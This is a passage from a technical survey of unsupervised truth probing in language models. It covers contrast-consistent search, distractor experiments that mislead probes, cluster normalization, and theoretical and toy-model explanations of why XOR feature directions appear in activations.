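5. Answer "yes" to a question if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" text and the "No" text.

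The loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 satisfies this but is useless, so the second term rewards confidence by penalizing pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. With both terms, a probe that gives every text the same probability has a loss of at least 0.2, which it reaches at a probability of 0.4.

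Without step 3, the probe could reach zero loss by calling every "Yes" text true and every "No" text false. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which compares CCS with several other probes, likewise notes that before normalization most of the difference within a pair probably comes from the appended token. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but the method works without that.)

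A probe for truth has the same loss as the opposite probe for falsehood, since reversing every answer leaves both terms of the loss unchanged when the probabilities in each pair add up to 1. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy.

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In another test, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered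 questions had a similar effect on the model's behavior, so the prefix may have hurt its answers because it was unfamiliar rather than because it was false.

### A correct answer is an XOR

Let a be +1 if the text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No", and let t be +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The text is correct when a and t agree, so incorrectness is their XOR.

| Text | a | t | at | Correct |
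|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| Are cats mammals? No | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |

In the three-direction model, the activation has terms for a, t and at. If half the questions have the answer yes, step 3 removes the a term and leaves the other two, just as centering on has_not left the XORs in Marks's data. CCS can't use the t term because it is the same for both texts in a pair. A probe along u_t gives both texts the same probability, so its CCS loss can't fall below 0.2. The at term has opposite signs in the two texts, so a probe along u_at with no constant gives them opposite scores, which the logistic function turns into probabilities that add up to 1. Increasing the weights then brings the confidence term as close to zero as desired.

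CCS therefore works only because mean subtraction is an incomplete erasure. If step 3 removed the answer word and all its XORs, the probe would have no truth signal to find. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks's write-up of his experiment, remarked that the original intuition behind CCS treats truth as a basic feature of the model, even though in contrast pairs it is "fundamentally an XOR".

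### Every other XOR fits the loss too

Suppose the questions also differ in some unrelated feature d, coded as ±1, which is the same for both texts in a pair. If the model has a direction for the XOR of d with the answer word, that XOR survives step 3 for the same reason. The difference between the two activations in a pair is then

2·s_at·t·u_at + 2·s_ad·d·u_ad

The loss does not favor the first term over the second. A probe along u_ad gives opposite scores to the two texts in every pair, as a truth probe does, but its answers in step 5 are the values of d.

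*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, coded as 1 or 0, a probe with the lowest possible loss can answer each question with h. This probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. Its confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The average in step 5 is h, so the probe answers each question with that feature. On a single text, the probe computes the XOR of h and "ends in No".

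Their second theorem starts from any probe, including an imperfect one. Wherever its answer differs from h, replace both probabilities in the pair, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The new probe always answers h and has the same loss as the old one. (This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1.)

These theorems are about the loss, not language models, so they can't show on their own that CCS fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to compute the alternative, or that training may never find it. On new questions, a linear probe can follow h only if the activation contains a direction for the XOR of h and the answer word.

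### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractors to the prompts. Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and they took activations from layer 30 of 80. In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended with a claim that the review was positive or negative. They appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both texts in a pair. They fitted each method with 50 random seeds.

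Without the extra words, CCS predicted the sentiment well, and so did k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), two simpler methods applied to the differences within pairs. With the extra words, all three predicted sentiment with about 50% accuracy. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS's results varied with the random seed, and many of its probes identified the extra word 100% of the time.

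The second experiment replaced the random word with a fictional expert's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", assigned at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and for T5-11B, an older Google model. For a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, the researchers stated it five times. Farquhar and colleagues note in a footnote that a simpler feature than Alice's belief fits the result equally well: whether Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") is the same as the answer word. This feature is the XOR of the two words, up to swapping yes and no.

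A third experiment used a prompt in which Alice avoids saying a text is about a company because she dislikes capitalism. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while PCA and k-means still mostly gave the right one.

The effect is not universal. On a topic-classification dataset, PCA and k-means recovered the right topic despite the added words "Banana" and "Shed", because the correct choice was more prominent in the activations than the added word. The random words also affected the instruction-tuned T5 less than the other models. These exceptions fit the researchers' explanation that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent. The paper's supervised comparison is less informative than it looks, because the researchers report logistic regression's accuracy on its training data.

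### The exchange between Marks and Shah

When Shah and his coauthors presented these results online, Marks was puzzled about why CCS would learn to detect "banana" in the "Banana" experiment. A probe that only detects "banana" gives both texts in a pair the same probability, so its consistency loss is high.

Shah replied that the probe had learned the XOR of "banana" and the answer word. Marks objected that step 3 removes the answer word. Shah agreed that it removes the word's own direction, but said that the XOR has a separate, nearly perpendicular direction, which the subtraction does not remove. He had seen this in PCA plots not included in the paper, though he didn't remember whether they came from this distractor or another.

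Marks answered that it "would be shocking" if language models generally had such directions. He proposed training a probe to distinguish "true" from "false" in prompts where the word is followed by "banana", then applying it to prompts where the word is followed by "shed". Shah expected high accuracy, because the probe would learn the word's own direction, which should be more prominent than the XOR. If normalization had first removed the word's direction, he expected the probe to learn the XOR and get nearly every "shed" prompt wrong. He also guessed that without step 3, CCS would have learned only the answer word in nearly all of his team's experiments.

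Marks's results on the city statements supported Shah's claim that an XOR with no obvious use can remain after mean subtraction, which was the point that mattered for CCS.

### Subtracting means within clusters

Shah doubted that more normalization could solve the problem, because the truth signal that CCS needs is itself an XOR with the answer word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster the averages with a standard algorithm, and do step 3 separately within each cluster.

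The averaging cancels everything that changes sign with the answer word. In the earlier example, this leaves t and d, each along its own direction. If d is much more salient than t, the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, d is constant, so ad is the answer word or its opposite, and subtracting the means removes it. The truth signal at survives because t varies within the cluster. This amounts to subtracting four means, one for each combination of answer word and distractor, without labels for the distractor.

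The table gives accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews with the language model Mistral-7B.

| Method | With random words | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with clusters | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with clusters | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues used clusters only for training. They normalized the test data as a whole, so the probe had to work with the distractor's XOR still present.

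The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. In the three-direction model, this is false whenever t has its own direction, and a language model reading a film review may well represent the review's sentiment before any answer appears. If t were the most salient feature of the averages, clustering would separate positive from negative reviews, and the subtraction would then remove the truth signal. The results suggest that this didn't happen often enough to undermine the method in these tests.

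The same experiments reproduced only some of the results of Farquhar and colleagues. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were near chance on sentiment, but only a few predicted her opinion. In the experiment with an anti-capitalist Alice, accuracy was high for three models with either kind of normalization.

Laurito and colleagues also explain why CCS and PCA tend to find the same features. Let X and Y be the projections of the two activations in a pair onto some direction. Because step 3 gives both a mean of zero,

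Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2·E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is positive when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA finds the direction with the greatest variance in the differences, so this direction also tends to have a low CCS loss. In Burns and colleagues' original experiments, PCA averaged 70.1%, only about a point below CCS.

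### Many good directions, or one?

In 2023, before the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger tested how special the direction CCS finds is. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate.

Probes with random weights did surprisingly well, averaging 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Choosing the better of the two ways to assign "yes" and "no" explains little of this, since with 400 test questions it raises the expected score of pure guessing from 50% to only 52%. A better explanation is that the contrast pairs and mean subtraction remove what the two texts share and the effect of the answer word. Truth may then account for much of the remaining difference, so even a random direction picks up some of it. CCS was still clearly better. One of its authors pointed out that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to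 a fifth.

Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. But when he removed the direction of the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50%. Roger concluded that a single direction contains all the linearly available information about truth, that the 20 good directions did not come from "intrinsic redundancy" in the data, and that CCS is inefficient at locating the information.

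Alex Mennen objected to the inference about redundancy. Suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates, each equal to the same quantity X plus a little independent noise. Someone could read X almost perfectly from any one coordinate, so they could delete 20 and still read X from the 21st. X is clearly redundant here, yet subtracting the average of the coordinates from each one removes it in a single step.

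Mennen showed that this is a fact of linear algebra. Suppose v·x + c gives the value of a feature exactly, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. Any direction w perpendicular to Σv satisfies

Cov(w·x, v·x) = wᵀΣv = 0

Once the direction Σv is deleted, no linear combination of the remaining activations is correlated with the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, the guardedness theorem shows that deleting the difference-in-means direction has the same effect, even when no linear probe is perfect. The drop to 50% accuracy that Roger found would have occurred in almost any dataset, and another reader reproduced it with random numbers.

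Linear algebra also explains the repeated successes. The CCS loss doesn't favor the direction whose deletion removes truth, since in Mennen's example one coordinate gives as low a loss as the average of all of them. This illustrates the difference between a probe vector and a representation vector, a distinction Schouten and Bloem also draw for contrast pairs. A model could produce Mennen's data by adding X along one vector, (1, 1, …, 1). Twenty successful probes therefore don't show that the model has 20 truth features, and one successful deletion doesn't rule out others.

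The CCS author who replied to Roger also noted that many boundaries can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space. The important question is whether the 20 probes give different answers. We could settle that by comparing their answers question by question, but not from their accuracy alone.

Roger also found that a CCS probe's loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a constant guess. Such a probe often labels both answers to a question true, or both false. It can still be accurate, because step 5 only requires the right answer to score higher than the wrong one. But these inconsistent labels make it hard to interpret the probe's outputs as the model's degrees of belief.

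### Negated statements and added context

Two later studies examine how such probes respond when the wording around the answer changes. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements, such as stereotypes, with safe ones, and appended "Yes" and "No" to each. From the four probabilities they computed two scores:

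- The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both the harmful and the safe statement, or rejects both.
- Polar consistency compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other. It is near zero when these match, and negative when the probe's preference depends on the answer word.

In one of the datasets, the two statements in each pair differ only by "not". The target is a three-way XOR because whether an answer endorses the safe view depends on the answer word, the presence of "not" and the claim without it. The researchers balanced the dataset well, with "not" in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so detecting the word alone separates the two with only about 53% accuracy.

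A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between the negated pairs and a dataset that also included rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. If the probe had responded to "not" merely as an extra token, "ttt" should have had much the same effect, so the scores seem to depend on the meaning of the negation. The evidence is weaker for small models, where only 19% of layers reached the 62.5% accuracy that the analysis required.

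These scores need careful interpretation, though, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a polar consistency of 0, the ideal value, and a contradiction index of 0.5. In the large models, the median contradiction index associated with at least 75% accuracy was 0.41, not far below 0.5. A probe that tracks what most people would endorse could also score as well as one that tracks what the model believes.

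Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether a probe's classification of a statement as true or false depends appropriately on the sentences before it. They used two sizes of LLaMA-2 and two versions of OLMo-7B. Each statement appeared alone, after a relevant premise, after an unrelated premise or after a string of random characters. The probes included two supervised methods, as well as CCS and a more stable variant of it.

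Relevant premises moved the probabilities in the right direction. In the smaller LLaMA-2, a logistic regression probe trained on examples with premises gave science-question answers an average probability of 0.92 when the premises supported them and 0.10 when the premises contradicted them. But for many of the probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or random characters changed the probability about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

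An irrelevant premise, like "Banana", is the same for both texts in a pair. If it shifted both scores equally, it could change the averaged probability somewhat but never reverse the verdict. To reverse it, the premise must affect the "correct" and "incorrect" versions differently, which again requires an interaction with the answer word. Supervised probes were also sensitive to irrelevant text, so labels alone don't prevent the problem.

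### With or without labels

The argument for unsupervised probes is that people don't know the answers to some questions and get others wrong. A supervised probe might learn what a human would say instead of what is true, and its accuracy on human labels wouldn't reveal this. CCS also finds patterns shared across datasets. A probe that Burns and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, and Roger found that one probe fitted to all the datasets did about as well as separate ones.

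Shah likes both linear probes and contrast pairs, but he would almost always use them with labels because he sees no good reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better. The distractor experiments support him where reliable labels exist. A random word agrees with the right answer half the time, so its XOR doesn't help logistic regression predict the labels, however salient it is. That explains the 94% in Laurito and colleagues' first experiment. Schouten and colleagues also found that logistic regression did better on the science questions. Trained without premises, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 63% for their variant of CCS. With premises, the figures were 96% and 87%.

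Supervision requires accurate labels even for systems that know things people don't. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it solves the harder problem, and they leave open which of the two approaches faces the greater difficulty. They expect new consistency rules to exclude simple distractors such as "Banana" but not the beliefs of a simulated person, which can be as consistent as the model's own. In practice CCS also needs labels to determine which end of its direction means "true", although Burns and colleagues describe a way to do this using logical conjunctions instead.

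## Why XOR directions exist in trained models

The strongest form of the claim that Marks tested is that a language model always linearly represents the XOR of any two features it linearly represents. He called this the representation of arbitrary XORs. If this were true, it would also apply to the XORs themselves, so a model with features a, b and c would represent both a XOR b and (a XOR b) XOR c. With n features there are 2^n − 1 such combinations, counting the features themselves, so 30 features would give more than a billion.

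Marks found this hard to believe, and it is impossible for large numbers of features. But his probes still detected XORs in LLaMA-2-13B that had no obvious use to the model. Marks, Shah and several readers of the write-up proposed explanations and tested some of them.

### At most 24 features in 5,120 dimensions

One commenter asked whether any function could map n yes-or-no features to a modest number of coordinates so that linear probes could recover every XOR of them, and another proved that no such function exists.

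Counting one dimension for each XOR would not prove this, because several can share a dimension. For example, the four combinations of two features a and b can be arranged with (0,0) in the middle of a triangle and the other three at its corners. A straight line can separate the middle point and any one corner from the other two corners, so linear probes can read a, b and a XOR b from only two dimensions. But they can no longer read OR, which would require separating the middle point from all three corners.

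The proof uses a table with a row for each of the 2^n combinations of feature values and a column for each XOR, including the XOR of no features, which is constant. Each entry is +1 if the XOR is false for that combination and −1 if it is true. If every XOR has a perfect linear probe on a d-dimensional activation, the probes' scores w·x + c form a second table with the same pattern of signs. Each score is a dot product of two (d + 1)-dimensional vectors, with the extra coordinate accounting for c, so the second table has rank at most d + 1.

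A theorem that Jürgen Forster published in 2002 gives a lower limit on that rank. For an N × N table H of +1s and −1s, any table with the same signs has a rank of at least N/‖H‖, where ‖H‖ is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. Here the columns of H are perpendicular and each has length √N, so ‖H‖ = √N. With N = 2^n this gives

d + 1 ≥ 2^(n/2)

For the 5,120 coordinates of LLaMA-2-13B, n can be at most 24, because 2^(n/2) is 4,096 at n = 24 and about 5,793 at n = 25. The true maximum may be lower.

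A large language model surely represents more than 24 features, so it can represent only some of their XORs. However, the proof assumes that the features occur in every combination, and most features are absent from most texts. If no text ever has more than two of the features, the XOR of any set of them is

(sum of the features in the set) − 2 × (sum of their pairwise ANDs)

When two features of the set are present, this is 2 − 2 = 0, the correct value. A model that represents 100 features and all their pairwise ANDs needs at most 5,050 dimensions, and linear probes could then read every XOR, even one of all 100 features. Such sparsity also explains the contrast between Forster's bound and the result of Garg and colleagues, who prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough to read m features if at most k are active at once. The number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially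 with the number of dimensions, whereas under Forster's bound it can grow only logarithmically.

The bound also assumes that the probes make no errors. If they are allowed to misclassify a small share of combinations on average, the required number of dimensions grows more slowly than exponentially.

None of this rules out XORs of pairs, the only kind Marks reported. Shah expected the signal to weaken as an XOR involves more features, so a model might have most pairwise XORs but few larger ones. Another reader guessed that models combine their most salient features with many others, but don't do this for less salient features. One could test Shah's idea on the city statements by training a probe for the XOR of has_alice, has_not and label. If a linear probe can use the three features and all their pairwise XORs, it can classify seven of the eight combinations correctly without any three-way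 signal, so the baseline would have to be 87.5% rather than 75%.

### Chance and redundancy

By layer 14, the features of a text have passed through many nonlinear functions, so one of the many directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation might separate the XOR by luck. To test this, Marks repeated the cities experiment on LLaMA-2-13B after shuffling its weights by permuting each parameter array along its last dimension. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but keeps basic statistics of the weights, such as their average size.

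Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, as expected, because the word "Alice" enters the network as the same vector every time, even if that vector is scrambled. But the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% baseline, and the probe for label did not generalize to new statements. In this experiment, a large activation and many nonlinear layers were therefore not enough to make the XOR readable. The shuffled network probably contained some joint effect of the two words, since random nonlinear functions are rarely exactly additive in their inputs. If so, the effect was too weak for a probe trained on 2,400 texts to detect.

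One reader objected that random weights are a poor test because training rewards general representations, which let later layers solve many prediction tasks with little further nonlinear computation. XORs might be a side effect of such representations, in which case there is no reason to expect them in a shuffled network. On this view the XOR is still incidental, but it results from training rather than luck. The reader predicted that XOR probes would be less accurate before layer 14, where the model has had fewer layers to build general representations. Marks reported only layer 14, so his results can't confirm this.

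Fabien Roger ran a simpler experiment. He passed random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten ReLU networks with random weights, each of which added its output to its input, as the blocks of a transformer do. (A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) He treated each coordinate of the input as a feature. Linear probes could read the XORs of these features when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when every coordinate was independent.

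The copies may help because they leave more dimensions free for pairwise products. In a network with 100 coordinates and 100 independent features, the features take up all the dimensions, so any pairwise product has to share directions with them. If the input is instead ten copies of ten features, the features need only ten dimensions, which leaves 90 for their 45 pairwise products.

Roger noted that transformers often represent the same information redundantly, though perhaps less than his networks needed. Spare dimensions also can't explain the whole difference between Marks's two networks, because the shuffled one processed the same texts with just as many dimensions. If redundancy is the explanation, the model must have acquired some of it in training, for example through several attention heads that all pick up the name.

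### Interference between features

Another reader hypothesizes that the model computes has_alice slightly differently when "not" is present, and has_not slightly differently when "Alice" is present, without ever computing the XOR itself. If these differences are consistent, the effect of negation depends on the name, which is what a surviving XOR indicates.

Attention provides a simple mechanism for XOR directions. An attention head assigns a score to each earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Because the weights add up to 1, a head that attends to both "Alice" and "not" gives each of them less weight when the other is present. Suppose that, before the division, "Alice" and "not" each count 1, "Bob" counts 0, and all the other tokens together count 1.

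| Text | Weight on "Alice" (h_A) | Weight on "not" (h_N) |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, affirmative | 0 | 0 |
| Alice, affirmative | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bob, negated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Alice, negated | 1/3 | 1/3 |

This head alone does not make the XOR readable. Plotted as points, the four pairs of weights form a quadrilateral with the XOR-true texts at one pair of opposite corners and the XOR-false texts at the other, so no line separates them. But suppose that other heads also bring in the two words at full strength, whatever else the text contains. With a and b equal to 1 when the words are present and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can compute

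6(h_A + h_N) − 2(a + b)

This is 0 for the first and last rows and 1 for the middle two, which is the XOR. The probe works in this example because the activation contains the same information twice (redundancy) and competition affects only one of the copies (interference).

Something similar could happen in the feed-forward blocks. If a neuron contributes to both features and one of them has already driven it close to the limit of its response, the other has less effect on it. The reader was less sure about the details here.

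The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody in the discussion tested it directly. It predicts that the XOR has low salience, which fits Marks's results, but other explanations predict that too. The reader also expected probes to score above 50% on XORs even in small models. This is a weak prediction because a probe that computes OR already gets 75%. Other readers looked for a score above 75% in Pythia-70m and found one only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

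The interference explanation also requires interference to be stronger in the trained model than in the shuffled one, since both have attention heads and nonlinear neurons. This is reasonable, because shuffled heads have no tendency to attend to names or negations. The reader proposed more direct tests. One was to train a small model on an artificial task that needs many features but none of their XORs, and then probe for the XORs. Another was to write the weights by hand, so that researchers know the network is not built to compute XORs.

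### A byproduct of other Boolean logic

The explanation that Marks considered most likely starts from features that a model does have reason to compute. His example takes a to be "the first name is Michael" and b to be "the last name is Jordan". A model that knows about the basketball player would benefit from a neuron for a AND b. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron is enough:

f = ReLU(a + b − 1)

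The neuron's output, f, is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If the model stores f in its own direction, a linear probe can compute a + b − 2f. This gives 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when exactly one is, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are. Any factor greater than 1 also works, because it brings the score for "both" below the score for "exactly one", so a threshold can separate "exactly one" from the other two cases.

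But "Alice" and "not" have no meaningful AND, so a neuron for it would be as mysterious as one for the XOR. Marks suggested that the model might instead have many useful features that each correlate weakly with the AND, beyond their correlation with either word alone. A probe could add up these weak signals, but it might need many of them. If each feature's joint signal is a tenth as large as its independent noise, one feature gives 54% accuracy, and a probe needs about 540 to reach 99%. Marks thought it would be surprising if two arbitrary words had so many such features, or a few with very little noise, but he still gave this explanation more weight than the others.

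The explanation also depends on how clearly the model represents the original features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a linear rule can only separate from those it can read as values within a small, bounded error of 0 or 1. When two features can be read this way, a layer of neurons can make their AND and OR readable with a small error too. When they are only separable, the gap between "yes" and "no" can be arbitrarily small, and there may be no layer that makes their AND and OR even separable.

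Adam Newgas's toy network in *Compressed Computation* shows how a model could end up combining unrelated features. Newgas trained it to output the AND of every pair of 100 binary inputs, exactly three of which were on at a time. The hidden layer usually had only 1,000 ReLU neurons, too few for each of the 4,950 pairs to have its own.

The network learned to use every neuron for every pair. Each neuron gives every input one of just two weights, in no apparent pattern. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes:

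- A gives both inputs a weight of 0.1.
- B1 gives v₁ a weight of 0.1 and v₂ a weight of −0.25.
- B2 gives v₁ a weight of −0.25 and v₂ a weight of 0.1.
- C gives both inputs a weight of −0.25.

With a constant of 0.05 added to each neuron's input, and ignoring the other 98 inputs, the neurons have these outputs:

| Neuron class | Neither input on | Only v₁ on | Only v₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
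| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, a B1 neuron receives 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.2 when only v₂ is on, so it outputs 0. No row is a weighted sum of the other three, so a linear readout can produce any function of v₁ and v₂:

AND = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C
XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

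The paper prints the formula for v₁ with B1 and B2 swapped, so on this table the printed version computes v₂. For example, when only v₂ is on, it gives 4 × 0.15 + (8/3) × 0.15 = 1. The swap doesn't change the size of the weights.

The ratio of about 2.4 comes from the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is 6.8 for v₁ and 16.3 for XOR. But these weights apply to whole classes, and the XOR formula relies most on C, which contains only one neuron in 16. If the readout spreads each class's weight evenly over its neurons, the weight vector for XOR is about 3.5 times as long as the one for v₁. With equal, independent noise in every neuron, the XOR reading would also be about 3.5 times as noisy.

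Newgas trained the network only on AND, so the readable XOR is a byproduct. The forum version of the work, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, extends the argument to unrelated features. Using more neurons for each calculation averages out more of the noise from other inputs, so a model that has to compute ANDs within two separate groups of features may do best to use all its neurons for both groups. A linear probe could then read the XOR of a feature from one group and a feature from the other, even though the model never needed to combine them. This would explain a readable XOR of "Alice" and "not" without a special neuron for the pair. But Newgas trained the network on all possible pairs, so the experiment did not test this extension.

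The learned first-layer weights may not be necessary. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights had a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Random weights did not make the XOR readable in Marks's shuffled LLaMA, but the conditions in the toy network were much more favorable. Its inputs were clean, only three of them were on at a time, and the published example of a frozen layer had 10,000 neurons for 100 inputs. The toy result and Roger's copied inputs both show that random nonlinear layers can make XORs readable under good conditions, while the shuffled LLaMA shows that the conditions are not always good enough.

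Sparsity matters for the trained version too. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, the network tended to learn cruder solutions, especially when it had few neurons. In one of them, the output for each pair was roughly 0.4(v₁ + v₂), which contains no joint signal. Newgas also acknowledges that the evidence for this kind of circuit in a real language model is only indirect.

### XORs that the model needs

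Shah divided the explanations into those in which XORs are incidental and those in which the model computes them because they help it predict text. He expected both kinds to be partly true.

Negation is the best candidate for a useful XOR, because whether a statement is true depends on the XOR of has_not and the truth of the statement without "not". Shah pointed out that a model might need an XOR with has_not to capture the effect of the word. A model could learn to XOR has_not with whatever else it represents and use only some of the results, and has_alice XOR has_not would then be one of the unused ones. Unlike the strongest form of the claim, this explanation doesn't imply that the model also computes XORs of three or more features.

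Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis but gave a counterexample, has_true XOR has_banana, from the variant with random text. This XOR has no apparent use and involves no negation, so a general tendency to combine "not" with other features can't explain it. At least some XORs therefore need another explanation. To explain them by their usefulness, one would have to argue that the model computes many XORs because it isn't clear in advance which ones will help.

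One reader thought this was reasonable for a transformer. Its early layers process a text before the model has determined what the text requires, so it may help to compute many combinations early and have later layers select from them. The reader predicted that useless XORs would disappear in models that predict almost perfectly, or in models trained to be sparse. Marks considered a similar possibility, that the first few layers compute XORs indiscriminately and later layers compute only what is needed. He noted that this could explain has_alice XOR has_not but not necessarily has_alice XOR label, because the truth of a statement is not an early, word-level feature.

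In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trains a transformer on a task that requires XOR. The task is to predict a cellular automaton, a row of on/off cells that all update at each step by a fixed rule. Here, a cell's next state is the XOR of its own state and the states of its two neighbors. The transformer has two layers and 64 coordinates per position. During training, Gray withheld direct feedback on one of the eight possible neighborhoods, so the model had to infer that part of the rule from errors at later steps.

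Gray used linear probes to look for the XOR at different layers of two models that had learned the rule completely. After the first layer, the probes could partly read the neighbors' states, but their accuracy on the XOR was at chance. After the second layer (which the paper calls "layer 1" because it numbers layers from 0), they read the XOR with 98.4% accuracy. In one model, a single neuron in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the XOR was true and 0.00 when it was false. Replacing the second layer's output with zeros reduced accuracy to 0%. This fits the other evidence that the XOR is computed there, but it is not a specific test, because all the model's predictions pass through that layer.

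Gray also proves that one transformer layer can compute any rule of this kind. Attention brings in the two neighbors' states, and eight ReLU neurons are enough to detect the eight possible neighborhoods. Four neurons are enough if the rule is XOR. A transformer can therefore compute a particular XOR with few neurons if training rewards it. Training rewards the XOR as strongly as possible in the automaton, where it is the correct output, but nothing comparable rewards has_alice XOR has_not in a language model.

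### How salient the XOR is

The principal components of the activations Marks studied give some idea of how much of its capacity the model might use for the XOR. The XOR appears in later components than has_not and has_alice, so it is less salient than either. These are impressions from scatter plots, and Marks did not report the variance along each feature's direction.

Lower salience fits both classes of explanation, so the plots can't distinguish between them. It is expected if the XOR is an accident of other computations. Shah argued that an XOR the model learned because it is useful should also be less salient, since it is less useful than the features it combines and training would devote less of the model's capacity to it.

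Marks wondered whether models store a record of which features are basic and use it to represent those features more strongly. If so, researchers might be able to use the same mechanism to find all the basic features. Shah and another reader thought a separate record was unnecessary, because a model could write derived features with smaller weights. Marks replied that some XORs should be as salient as basic features, and that accidents could hardly explain those. Shah agreed, and attributed those XORs to their usefulness and the rest to accident.

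A feature can be salient even if it is formally an XOR of two others. In the city statements, the truth of the unnegated statement is has_not XOR label, yet in early layers it can be more salient than label, the truth of the whole statement. A model has to retrieve Oslo's location before it can apply the "not", so the unnegated truth is computationally more basic.

Marks's measurements don't establish how quickly salience falls as XORs become less useful. This matters even for probes that aren't trained to detect XORs, because a salient XOR direction can make them misclassify inputs when another feature changes.

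## Whether a probe still works when another feature changes

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements about cities. The feature "is about geography" never varies across these statements, so a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects the XOR of truth with that feature fit the data equally well. The XOR's relation to truth reverses on statements about films, so a probe that uses the XOR classifies true statements as false.

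Marks argued in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that if XORs are as salient as the features they combine, a probe should drop to chance accuracy whenever any represented feature differs between the training and test data, even for a change as small as moving from film reviews to product reviews. But probes often transfer fairly well, and they tend to get worse gradually as the new data becomes less like the old. Marks could not fully reconcile this transfer with his evidence for XORs. The three-direction model shows how probes can transfer even when the activations represent XORs.

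### What the probe learns when a feature never varies

Let a be the feature the probe should detect and b some other feature, each coded as ±1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction:

x = s_a·a·u_a + s_b·b·u_b + s_ab·(ab)·u_ab + noise

If b is −1 in every training example, then ab = −a, and the activation becomes

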